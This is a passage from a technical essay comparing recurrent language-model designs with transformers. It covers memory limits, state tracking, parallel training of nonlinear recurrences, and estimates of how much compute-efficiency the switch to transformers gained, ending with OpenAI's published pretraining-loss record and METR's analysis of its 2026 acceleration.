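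The table's fixed size gives it the same weakness as a hidden state. It can keep associations apart only if their keys are at right angles to one another, and keys of 64 numbers allow at most 64 such directions. In Schlag and colleagues' tests with keys of this size, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 associations, while softmax attention had difficulty only above 500.

The gap between softmax and linear attention was smaller on real text. The models had 16 layers and about 90 million parameters, and were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia with contexts of 384 words. Softmax attention reached a perplexity of 29.6 and linear attention 33.0, a difference in loss of 0.11. An improved rule, which erases the old value for a key before writing a new one, reached 31.5. When the memory carried over from one segment to the next, linear attention's perplexity rose above 260, but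 the improved rule still worked.

Schmidhuber's 1991 method lacked the sharp selection of the softmax and a memory that grows with the text. But a simplified form of his rule works fairly well in a deep modern network. Schmidhuber had no such network, nor the computers and text to train one.

### The price of a long context

The transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length. At moderate lengths, this adds little to the total arithmetic. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the ratio of the arithmetic that depends on context length to the rest is n/(12d), where n is the number of tokens and d is the width of the model. For a model 1,600 numbers wide, the comparisons take about 5 percent as much arithmetic as everything else at 1,024 tokens, the same amount at 19,200, and about five times as much at 100,000.

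Memory grows too, though only in proportion to the length of the context. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that an ordinary attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model stores 512 megabytes of keys and values for a context of 32,000 tokens. Sharing keys and values among heads reduces this to 128 megabytes. A modern recurrent layer needs about one megabyte at any length.

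### Tracking a changing state

Recurrent networks are better suited to tasks in which a small state changes many times. For example, given five cups in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, a recurrent network can update the arrangement after each instruction and then forget the instruction. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that a state of four numbers is enough for five objects if the moves are certain. If each move is only probable, the most direct method needs a number for each of the 120 possible arrangements.

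A transformer has to combine the whole list in a fixed number of layers. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory, which sorts problems by the depth of the circuits needed to solve them. Any problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, in which the depth stays the same however long the input is. Rearranging five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, where depth grows with the logarithm of the length. If the two classes differ, as the argument assumes, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem for lists of every length. The cup problem also represents more useful tasks, because any other state-tracking problem in NC¹ can be converted into one about rearranging five objects, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). Mishra and colleagues count following chess moves and evaluating programs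 among the tasks that are at least as hard.

In an experiment with three objects, Mishra and colleagues trained a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM that was introduced in 2014, on lists of 128 moves. It was still at least 99.5 percent accurate on lists of 512 moves. They tested only recurrent designs, but Jelassi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which LSTMs easily handled new cases of a simple memory task and transformers did not.

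A transformer can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, as chatbots do when they reason before answering. Each token it writes then serves as a stored state for the next, which brings back the step-by-step computation that the transformer avoids in training.

A network can also combine the two kinds of memory. Merrill and colleagues took Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, and replaced the three quarters of its attention layers that were limited to a window of recent tokens. The replacement was a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, which descends from the improved fast weight rule of 2021. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49 percent fewer. The remaining quarter kept ordinary attention because recurrent layers alone are poor at copying and recall.

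## Old recurrent cells inside modern networks

Researchers have come closest to training an old design with modern resources by replacing the attention layers of a modern network with an old recurrent cell. Mishra and colleagues did this in 2026 to get baselines for M²RNN, their own recurrent layer.

The models differed only in their sequence mixer. Each had about 410 million parameters and 24 layers, and was trained on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, in the same order and in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Width, feed-forward layers, RMSNorm, the AdamW optimiser and the learning rate were also the same. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each run took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 60,000 times as much as Bengio's AP News network and almost eight billion times as much as Elman's.

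| Sequence mixer | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain recurrent network | 33.74 | 13.0% | 48.9% |
| GRU (2014) | 25.80 | 26.1% | 53.7% |
| Mamba-2 (2024) | 22.93 | 32.8% | 54.3% |
| M²RNN (2026) | 22.92 | 34.0% | 54.2% |
| Attention (transformer) | 23.32 | 33.4% | 52.9% |

WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. In LAMBADA, a model must predict a passage's last word, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The average covers LAMBADA and nine multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would give an overall score of about 33 percent.

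The plain network is clearly the worst, but it is a working language model. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a transformer would need about a ninth of the compute to match the plain network's loss on WikiText, and a little over half to match the GRU's. These estimates are rough because Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent on other text and with well-chosen model sizes.

The plain network did worse than the transformer mainly on tests that include a text to read. It scored 20 points lower on LAMBADA and 7 points lower on SciQ, where each science question comes with a supporting passage. On short questions without a passage, it did slightly better, scoring 62.5 against 59.8 percent on the easier set of school science questions and 69.7 against 68.9 percent on everyday physics. A likely reason is that a network stores much of its general knowledge in the feed-forward layers, which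 were the same in both models.

Mishra and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 7 billion parameters, of which only 1.1 billion are active for each token. The plain network's perplexity was 17.65, the GRU's 14.80 and the transformer's 14.94. The GRU also matched the transformer on LAMBADA and beat it on average accuracy, 64.4 to 61.8 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe GRUs as significantly worse than transformers at language modelling, which these figures do not support. But nobody tuned the learning rate for each design, so the transformer may not have performed at its best.

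### How close the plain network is to Elman's

The plain recurrent layer computes h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + x(t)), which is Elman's equation with a slightly different S-shaped curve. The layer may also mix its units less than Elman's did. In Elman's network, all 150 hidden units fed into one another. In the researchers' code library, open-lm-engine's *xma.layers.rnn.op* divides the hidden state into heads, each with its own small table of recurrent weights, and *xma.layers.gru* does the same for the GRU.

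The rest of the network and its training are new. Elman's network had one hidden layer, while this one has 24 recurrent layers with 1,360 hidden numbers each, alternating with feed-forward layers, as well as residual connections and normalisation. Unlike Elman's program, modern training sends the error back through the sequence and clips the error signal if it grows too large. The tokeniser, optimiser and text are also modern.

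The experiment therefore tests only the sequence mixer and gives the old cell every other advantage. It shows that the cell alone did not rule out language modelling at this scale. It does not show how Elman's whole network would have done with 100 billion tokens. The vanishing signal and the single layer would probably have limited that network long before its cell did.

### A bigger memory or a gate

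Mishra and colleagues blame the plain network's results on the size of its hidden state. Each of its layers carries 1,360 numbers from one token to the next, while each M²RNN layer carries 86,016. Making the plain network's state that large is impractical because its recurrent matrix W needs a weight for every pair of hidden numbers, which would be 7.4 billion weights per layer.

M²RNN avoids this by storing a table instead of a list, as the fast weight programmers of 1991 did:

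Z(t) = tanh(H(t−1) W + k(t) ⊗ v(t))

H(t) = f(t) H(t−1) + (1 − f(t)) Z(t)

The state H is a matrix, for instance 64 by 16 in each head, so W is only 16 by 16. Keys, values and queries work as in linear attention, and the forget gate f sets how much of the old state remains. Unlike linear attention, M²RNN keeps a tanh between steps.

But the plain network differs from M²RNN in two ways, since it has neither the table nor the gate. Mishra and colleagues also tested each change separately, and the WikiText perplexities were:

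| | Hidden state is a list | Hidden state is a table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No forget gate | 33.74 | 26.41 |
| Forget gate | 26.95 | 22.92 |

Either change on its own closes about 60 percent of the gap in loss, so the gate helps nearly as much as the bigger memory. The GRU result also suggests that gates matter. The GRU has exactly as many hidden numbers as the plain network but reached a perplexity of 25.80, helped by its gates and by 16 percent more parameters. The paper's conclusion that state size is the main cause is therefore too strong for perplexity. Much of the plain network's deficit comes from lacking a gated additive memory, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already described in 1997.

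The evidence that state size matters is stronger for retrieval. On tests that require recalling a fact hidden in a long text, the plain network and the GRU both scored close to zero, so gates did not help. On questions about real documents, both scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, which have large table-shaped states. Mishra and colleagues also varied the size of M²RNN's tables while keeping the model at 410 million parameters. Enlarging the tables from 16 by 16 to 64 by 32 lowered perplexity only from 24.24 to 22.83 but raised the average retrieval score from 19.8 to 27.1 percent.

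Even with these tables, purely recurrent models retrieved much less than the transformer, but a hybrid with one attention layer for every seven M²RNN layers beat the transformer by 12.3 points at the smaller size. Recurrence with a tanh between steps seems to add its own benefit to such hybrids. Replacing a single recurrent layer with M²RNN in a 7-billion-parameter hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet lowered perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07.

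### Solving for every time step at once

Recurrent networks with a nonlinear step are slow to train because their hidden states must be computed one after another. In *ParaRNN* (2025), Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple got around this constraint, which let them train LSTM and GRU variants with 7 billion parameters.

Their method treats all the hidden states of a sequence as unknowns in one system of equations, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)) for every t. It starts from a crude guess for each state, computed as if the previous state were zero, which the GPU can do for all positions at once. The guesses do not fit together, and Newton's method corrects them. It replaces the curve f by its tangent at the current guess, which turns the system into one that is easy to solve:

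δ(t) = J(t) δ(t−1) + r(t)

Here δ(t) is the correction to the state at step t, and r(t) is the amount by which the current guesses violate the equation for that step. J(t), the Jacobian from the section on residual connections, measures how much the previous state affects this one.

Each correction still depends on the one before it, but now only through multiplication and addition, so two steps can merge into one. If the first multiplies by a₁ and adds b₁, and the second multiplies by a₂ and adds b₂, together they multiply by a₂a₁ and add a₂b₁ + b₂. The GPU can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and cover 2,048 tokens in 11 rounds. It then updates the guesses and repeats the merging with new tangents.

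A network with one hidden unit shows how fast this works. Suppose h(t) = tanh(0.5 h(t−1) + x(t)) and the inputs are 1, 0.5 and −0.5.

| Time step | First guess | After one correction | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 3 | −0.462 | −0.149 | −0.146 |

A second correction makes the third value exact as well. The method could need as many corrections as there are tokens, which would make it useless. For Danieli and colleagues' cells, three corrections were enough at every stage of training and for all the sequence lengths they tried. A sequence of 2,048 tokens therefore takes 33 rounds instead of 2,048 steps, and the measured speedup over step-by-step computation reached 665 times.

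The difficulty is that J is large. For a state of 4,096 numbers, it has nearly 17 million entries for every token, and merging two steps means multiplying two such tables. Danieli and colleagues made this practical by changing the cells so that each hidden unit receives only its own previous value, which makes all the entries of J that link different units zero. In the LSTM of 1997, every gate could respond to every unit. The modified LSTM is in effect a large collection of one-unit LSTMs that run side by side, and the feed-forward layers combine their results afterwards.

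### Seven billion parameters without attention

Danieli and colleagues trained their variants at four sizes, alongside a transformer and Mamba-2. They chose the learning rate separately for each model. The table gives the perplexities on held-out web text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Transformer | LSTM variant | GRU variant | Mamba-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 million | 10.5 billion | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
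| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 57.7 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 138.4 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

The largest runs took almost 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than a million times the compute of Bengio's AP News network. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, the LSTM variant would need about 1.7 times as much compute to match the transformer at the smallest size, while the transformer would need about 1.5 times as much to match the LSTM variant at the largest. A recurrent cell with a fixed-size memory therefore did not fall further behind as the models grew, at least on average loss with contexts of 2,048 tokens.

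Results on other tests were less favorable to the recurrent models. At 2.9 billion parameters, the LSTM variant had a slightly lower perplexity than the transformer but scored 24 percent on the harder school science questions, compared with 31 percent for the transformer and about 25 percent for guessing. At 7 billion, it led 37 to 34 percent on that test but trailed 58 to 61 percent on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the LSTM variant scored 25.3 percent and the transformer 23.1. Both scores are at the level of guessing, so MMLU doesn't show which model is better.

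The recurrent models also had parts that the transformer lacked, including two that Danieli and colleagues took from Mamba. A short convolution before the cell mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it, which gives the cell a window of recent tokens somewhat like the input to Bengio's network. A gated normalisation layer follows the cell. In tests where single-layer models had to look up the value that belongs to a key, neither the recurrent variants nor Mamba-2 could solve the task without these additions.

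Mishra and colleagues object to the simplified recurrence. They argue that cutting the links between hidden units substantially reduces what the cell can compute, while keeping them would make the Jacobians too large to store. They add that nobody knows in advance how many corrections a new cell will need, so running the steps in order may take less computation.

Danieli and colleagues did give up the links between units, as the first objection says, but it is unclear how much this hurts performance in practice. Their one-unit cells can still do things that a single attention layer cannot. Both the GRU and LSTM variants were perfect at deciding whether a string of 100 binary digits contains an odd number of ones, while the transformer and Mamba-2 did little better than guessing. The objection about speed is weaker for these cells. At 7 billion parameters, a training step took 18 percent longer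 with the GRU variant than with the transformer, and 38 percent longer with the LSTM variant. Danieli and colleagues warn that other cells may need more corrections.

### Taking the nonlinearity out

The corrections become unnecessary if the cell is linear in its previous state to begin with. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, a team that includes Yoshua Bengio, reduced the LSTM and the GRU to minimal versions with this property. They started from the LSTM with a forget gate and made three changes. The gates and the candidate for storage now depend only on the current token, not on the previous hidden state. The S-shaped curves that kept the stored values between −1 and 1 are gone, and so is the output gate. The result, minLSTM, is

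h(t) = f(t) h(t−1) + i(t) g(t)

where f and i are gates and g is a plain weighted sum of the inputs. A program can compute all three for the whole text in advance, and what remains is a chain of multiplications and additions that it can merge in pairs. When the input and the hidden state are the same size, minLSTM has 38 percent of the LSTM's parameters. The minimal GRU, minGRU, has 33 percent of the GRU's. In Feng and colleagues' speed tests, both trained about as fast as Mamba.

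The minLSTM keeps little of the 1997 LSTM cell except the gated additive memory. Its gates do not depend on what the cell has already stored, so it cannot, for example, skip the second occurrence of a name because the first is already in memory. Feng and colleagues argue that stacking layers can compensate for this, since the gates in higher layers receive the output of the layer below, which does depend on earlier tokens.

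Hochreiter and his colleagues made a similar change in the xLSTM, their 2024 successor to the LSTM, which has two kinds of cell. The sLSTM keeps a nonlinear step and a vector of hidden values, so it has to run in sequence. The mLSTM has a linear step and stores its memory in a matrix. The table below compares these cells with the others.

| Cell | Memory | Gates depend on earlier states | Step is nonlinear |
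| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM (1997) and GRU (2014) | list | yes | yes |
| Danieli and colleagues' variants | list | each unit's own state only | yes |
| minLSTM and minGRU | list | no | no |
| mLSTM | table | no | no |
| M²RNN | table | no | yes |

The mLSTM has the largest body of evidence. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares it with transformers of the Llama 2 design in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. The mLSTM models had lower loss at equal compute from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. Hochreiter co-wrote the paper, and the training recipe for both designs came from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have favoured the mLSTM. Still, the lead held over more than four orders of magnitude of compute, so a recurrent design does not have to fall behind as compute grows.

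This is weak evidence about the LSTM of the 1990s, despite the mLSTM's name. Its linear step and table of associations make the mLSTM closer to Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers with added gates than to the LSTM cell of 1997. Its blocks also include the transformer's feed-forward layers.

Beck and colleagues suggest that the mLSTM led mainly because its mixer used less compute, which left more for other parameters, and that better memory had little to do with it. For a given compute budget, the best mLSTM model was larger than the best transformer. When they plotted loss against size for the best models of both kinds, the points fell close to a single line, so the two mixers did about equally well at equal size.

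The saving grows with the length of the context, and most of the runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, comparing that many tokens increases the arithmetic by about two thirds in a transformer that represents each token with 1,024 numbers. Consistent with this, Beck and colleagues found that the best size for a transformer shrank as they lengthened the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, while the best size for an mLSTM model hardly changed.

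## LSTM against transformer at equal compute

The recurrent cells in those experiments ran inside deep modern networks. Language modellers before 2017 did not place the LSTM in such networks, and the switch from their designs to the transformer changed nearly every part of the model at once. Estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from the whole switch range from about 7-fold to more than 1,000-fold. Much of this spread comes from the different training budgets they assume.

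### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used statistics on models that other people had trained. They collected about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, each tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of mostly newspaper text. For each model they recorded the loss, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the publication date. They then fitted a formula of this form:

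loss = A / (N · e^(gt))^α + B / (D · e^(ht))^β

Here t is the publication date in years, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text. The fit sets g, h and the other constants. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so g and h together give the growth in effective compute from better methods alone.

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, though their data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, so it contributed about six of the ten orders of magnitude in effective compute. Later papers often attach the 22,000 figure to the whole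 period from 2012.

Ho and colleagues also took particular pairs of models and used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to the other among the factors that contributed to it. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the factors could have changed. In the invented example in the first section, the better design accounted for 8 percent of the gap if it came first and 52 percent if it came second, so its Shapley share is 30 percent.

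| From | To | More parameters and text | Better methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | 75% | 25% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3, 2021 | 81% | 19% |

"Better methods" is a loose label. The formula contains only the publication date, so this column covers everything that improved over time, including the quality of the training text.

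### Seven times or sixty

To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added a factor that multiplies the loss of every transformer in the data by the same amount. In the best fit, this factor lowered the loss by 4.6 percent, equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute (95 percent interval 3.3 to 45.7 times). On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the total 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of average progress.

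Gundlach and colleagues instead cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain. The only figure near that in the March 2024 text of Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* is 61, which comes from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's comparison of a 2017 transformer with a 2014 recurrent network at translating English into French. The 60 may come from that comparison, in which case it applies to translation. Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models is 7.2-fold.

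The formula behind the 7.2 could hardly have detected a gain that grows with compute, even if there was one. It uses a factor that lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size, which gives almost the same gain at every budget (6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵). Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents change over time. These predicted held-out models about as well as the version they chose, so their data cannot show whether the gain grows with compute.

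### Whitfill's objection

The formula also assumes that everyone's methods are equally good at any date. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that this assumption can bias the result if the quality of a laboratory's methods is related to how much compute it uses.

Suppose laboratory A has ten times the compute of laboratory B in the same year, but B's methods are twice as efficient. A's effective compute is then only five times B's. The formula attributes the difference in their losses to the full factor of ten, so it underestimates the effect of compute. If a later model beats an earlier one of the same size by that same difference in loss, its methods are five times as efficient, but the formula gives ten. When the laboratory with more compute also has the better methods, the formula overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates the improvement in methods.

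In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Taken literally, that extreme case would turn the 22,000 into about 3. The newsletter still favours rapid progress because several other estimation methods also point to it. But those methods also rely mostly on published models, a problem that experiments avoid.

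### Changing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models on C4, a collection of web text. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older or different version, and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
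| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU nonlinearity | GELU nonlinearity | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | below 1.05 |

Rotary encoding marks positions by rotating the queries and keys, and SwiGLU is a gated nonlinearity. Neither change improves compute efficiency by as much as a factor of two.

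The gains do not multiply either. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older versions of everything in the table except the optimiser. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern transformer 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. These measured gains come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9 instead. The first is about twice the fitted figure, but both are still below the products.

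A likely reason is that the parts of a network suit one another. An old part does more harm in a network built around its replacement than it did in its original network, so tests that change one part at a time exaggerate what each contributed. The factor of five for residual connections in an earlier section may be exaggerated in the same way, and multiplying it by the gain from normalisation could overstate their combined effect.

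Critics have complained that the study tests too few techniques. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists many from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues left out. Most of these refine the transformer and came years after it, so they have little bearing on how the transformer compares with the LSTM.

### Why the gain grows with compute

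For the main comparison, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, retro transformers over the same range of widths, and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters. They trained every model on 128-token sequences, with 40 training tokens per parameter. By the usual rule, the largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷, which is roughly 25 times the compute of Bengio's AP News network.

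For each design they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute C and fitted a curve:

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is not fully predictable.

| Design | A | α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements made since 2017 act much like a constant factor. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so its loss falls more slowly and the transformer's advantage increases as compute grows.

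To see how fast, suppose that a retro transformer trains with compute C, and call the compute that an LSTM needs for the same loss C′. The two losses are equal when

39.7 · C′^(−0.067) = 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the gain:

C′/C = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) · C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 · C^0.33

With these exponents, every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every compute budget.

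| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130 |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10²³ | 600 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |

Only the top of this table was measured directly. Gundlach and colleagues report that the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. By their fit, the LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach 4.4, several times more than its largest run used, so the 29 is partly an extrapolation. They estimate a gain of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017.

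The first row matters most for the 1990s. At the 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP that Bengio and colleagues used, the formula gives a gain of about 10. That is a real advantage, but tiny compared with the twenty-billion-fold difference in compute between their network and a current frontier model.

### From 352 to 3,360

The last row of the table corresponds to a large training run of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues give 1,309 for this row rather than 1,400, presumably because the exponents they printed are rounded. They split the 1,309 into a factor of 352 for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and a factor of 3.7 for a better balance between parameters and text.

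The second factor comes from a correction to earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The earlier study went wrong because it used small models, left out embedding parameters, and used the same warm-up period for every run.

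At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the two rules lead to very different models:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan, 2020 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 6 billion | 370 billion | 2.12 |

By the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a trainer who followed the Chinchilla rule could reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute than one who followed the rule of Kaplan and colleagues. The gain grows with the compute budget once models are larger than those Kaplan and colleagues tested. But the calculation compares two rules, and it is unclear how many developers followed either. Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation and got a factor of 2 to 4.

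Rebalancing needs no new component, only more text and a smaller network, so it belongs with data as much as with design.

Gundlach and colleagues then add a factor of 2.6 for improvements that help equally at every scale. It combines a factor of 2, estimated in other papers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with a factor of 1.33 from their own experiments. The total is 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or about 3,360 after rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of this total and rebalancing for another 16 percent.

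An earlier version of the paper gave larger figures. Epoch AI's newsletter quotes that version's total as more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP, which seemed to match Ho and colleagues' 22,000 almost exactly. The current fits give about 6,600 when extended to the same budget. At 2023 budgets, the paper's figure is now lower than Ho and colleagues' by a factor of 6.5. The difference might come from better data, better tokenisers, many small improvements or errors in the exponents.

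The mismatch is much larger at small scale. Even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts, tokenisers and data, the gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP is about 76-fold. Improvements by a factor of thousands in those years occurred only with large compute budgets.

### Progress relative to what

If a gain grows with compute, measured progress in methods can continue after people stop inventing new ones. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a laboratory that trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design every year on a larger budget. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so by the formula above, the design's gain over an LSTM grows by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, a year (their figure is 63 percent). Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series of models has a constant gain of 2, so there is no measured progress.

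So a statement such as "methods improve threefold a year" has no definite meaning until someone names the old method and the budget. This also makes it hard to divide the credit between architecture and compute. Most of the 352 exists only because budgets grew, and the same growth would have achieved much less with the LSTM. The invented example in the first section had this kind of interaction, and these experiments suggest that the real one is large.

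### How far to trust the extrapolation

The fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the largest runs reach 1 or 2 × 10¹⁷, so an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude rests on data covering about one. The fits are tight, with 95 percent intervals of at most 0.001 on the exponents, but this shows only that the points lie on a smooth line within the measured range.

Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents is off by 25 percent. If the curves must still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain of 3,360 becomes a range from 485 to 35,860. If A is held fixed instead, the range is 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is too harsh because it also changes the predicted losses at compute budgets where they measured the actual loss. The order of magnitude of the gain is therefore very uncertain, though the switch to the transformer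 and the rebalancing together account for most of it in every case.

The choice of LSTM matters at least as much. Gundlach and colleagues used single-layer LSTMs throughout the main comparison because earlier work had found one layer competitive at about 10 million parameters, and their own two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size. But using one layer makes the comparison strange as the models grow. The widest transformer has 16 layers and about 16 million parameters outside its word table. The widest LSTM has one layer and about 1.2 million parameters outside its word table, which holds the other 94 percent. Making a one-layer LSTM larger mostly means giving it longer word vectors, and it would be surprising if that scaled as well as adding layers.

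The transformer can use its extra depth because it has residual connections and normalisation layers, which this LSTM lacked. Part of the difference in exponents may therefore come from those components and not from attention. The experiments by Danieli and colleagues in the previous section support this reading. At almost 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, their modified LSTM cell inside a deep modern network slightly outperformed the transformer, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that an LSTM needs about a thousand times as much compute as a transformer at that scale. The changes to the cell may explain some of this discrepancy, and the extrapolation from the curves may be wrong. Either way, the 352 does not measure attention's contribution.

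The short sequences make it even less likely that attention explains the gap. Access to distant text helps little when a sequence has only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs do about as well as transformers on tokens early in the context. But the training signal for the LSTMs in this comparison went back only 32 tokens, which may have hurt their performance.

Tuning is another weakness. Gundlach and colleagues used short runs to find the best learning rate for each design separately, testing eight candidates at each of eleven widths. They took most other LSTM settings from a 2017 study of much smaller datasets. One of those settings, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, worked badly on web text. Removing it lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings may be wrong too. The researchers concede that the field spent years finding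 good scaling recipes for transformers, and that nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs.

The transformer's exponent of 0.093 is easier to check than the LSTM result. It agrees with an independent study that found 0.092 to 0.106 using the same tokeniser and similar data. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with different text and a different tokeniser, so exponents depend on more than the architecture.

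Epoch AI's newsletter calls the idea of scale-dependent gains plausible but expresses reluctance to rely on one paper. It describes the method as "heroically extrapolating" and says the pattern might change at larger scales. It also questions whether scale explains everything, because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The newsletter attributes more of that progress to better data, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a larger gain from data than from model design between 2019 and 2025. The gain they found from design, 3.7 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, covers the changes from GPT-2 to a 2025 transformer, so it is further evidence that refinements to the transformer have been modest.

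There is therefore good evidence that the transformer was several times more efficient than a one-layer LSTM at small compute budgets, and fairly good evidence that its advantage grew over the measured range. The figure of 352 is a guess. Nobody has run that comparison, because an LSTM that matched the transformer would have needed several hundred times as much compute as one of the larger training runs of 2023.

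### The acceleration of 2026

Frontier laboratories could provide much better data, because their training runs are hundreds of millions of times larger than those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI published some in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should share their models' losses as a basis for safety standards, and released OpenAI's record. The record gives the loss of models from GPT-3.5 onward on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase, measured before the later training that turns a model into an assistant. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

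*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the 13-model record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a power law with steadily growing compute, each year's fall would instead be a little smaller than the last.

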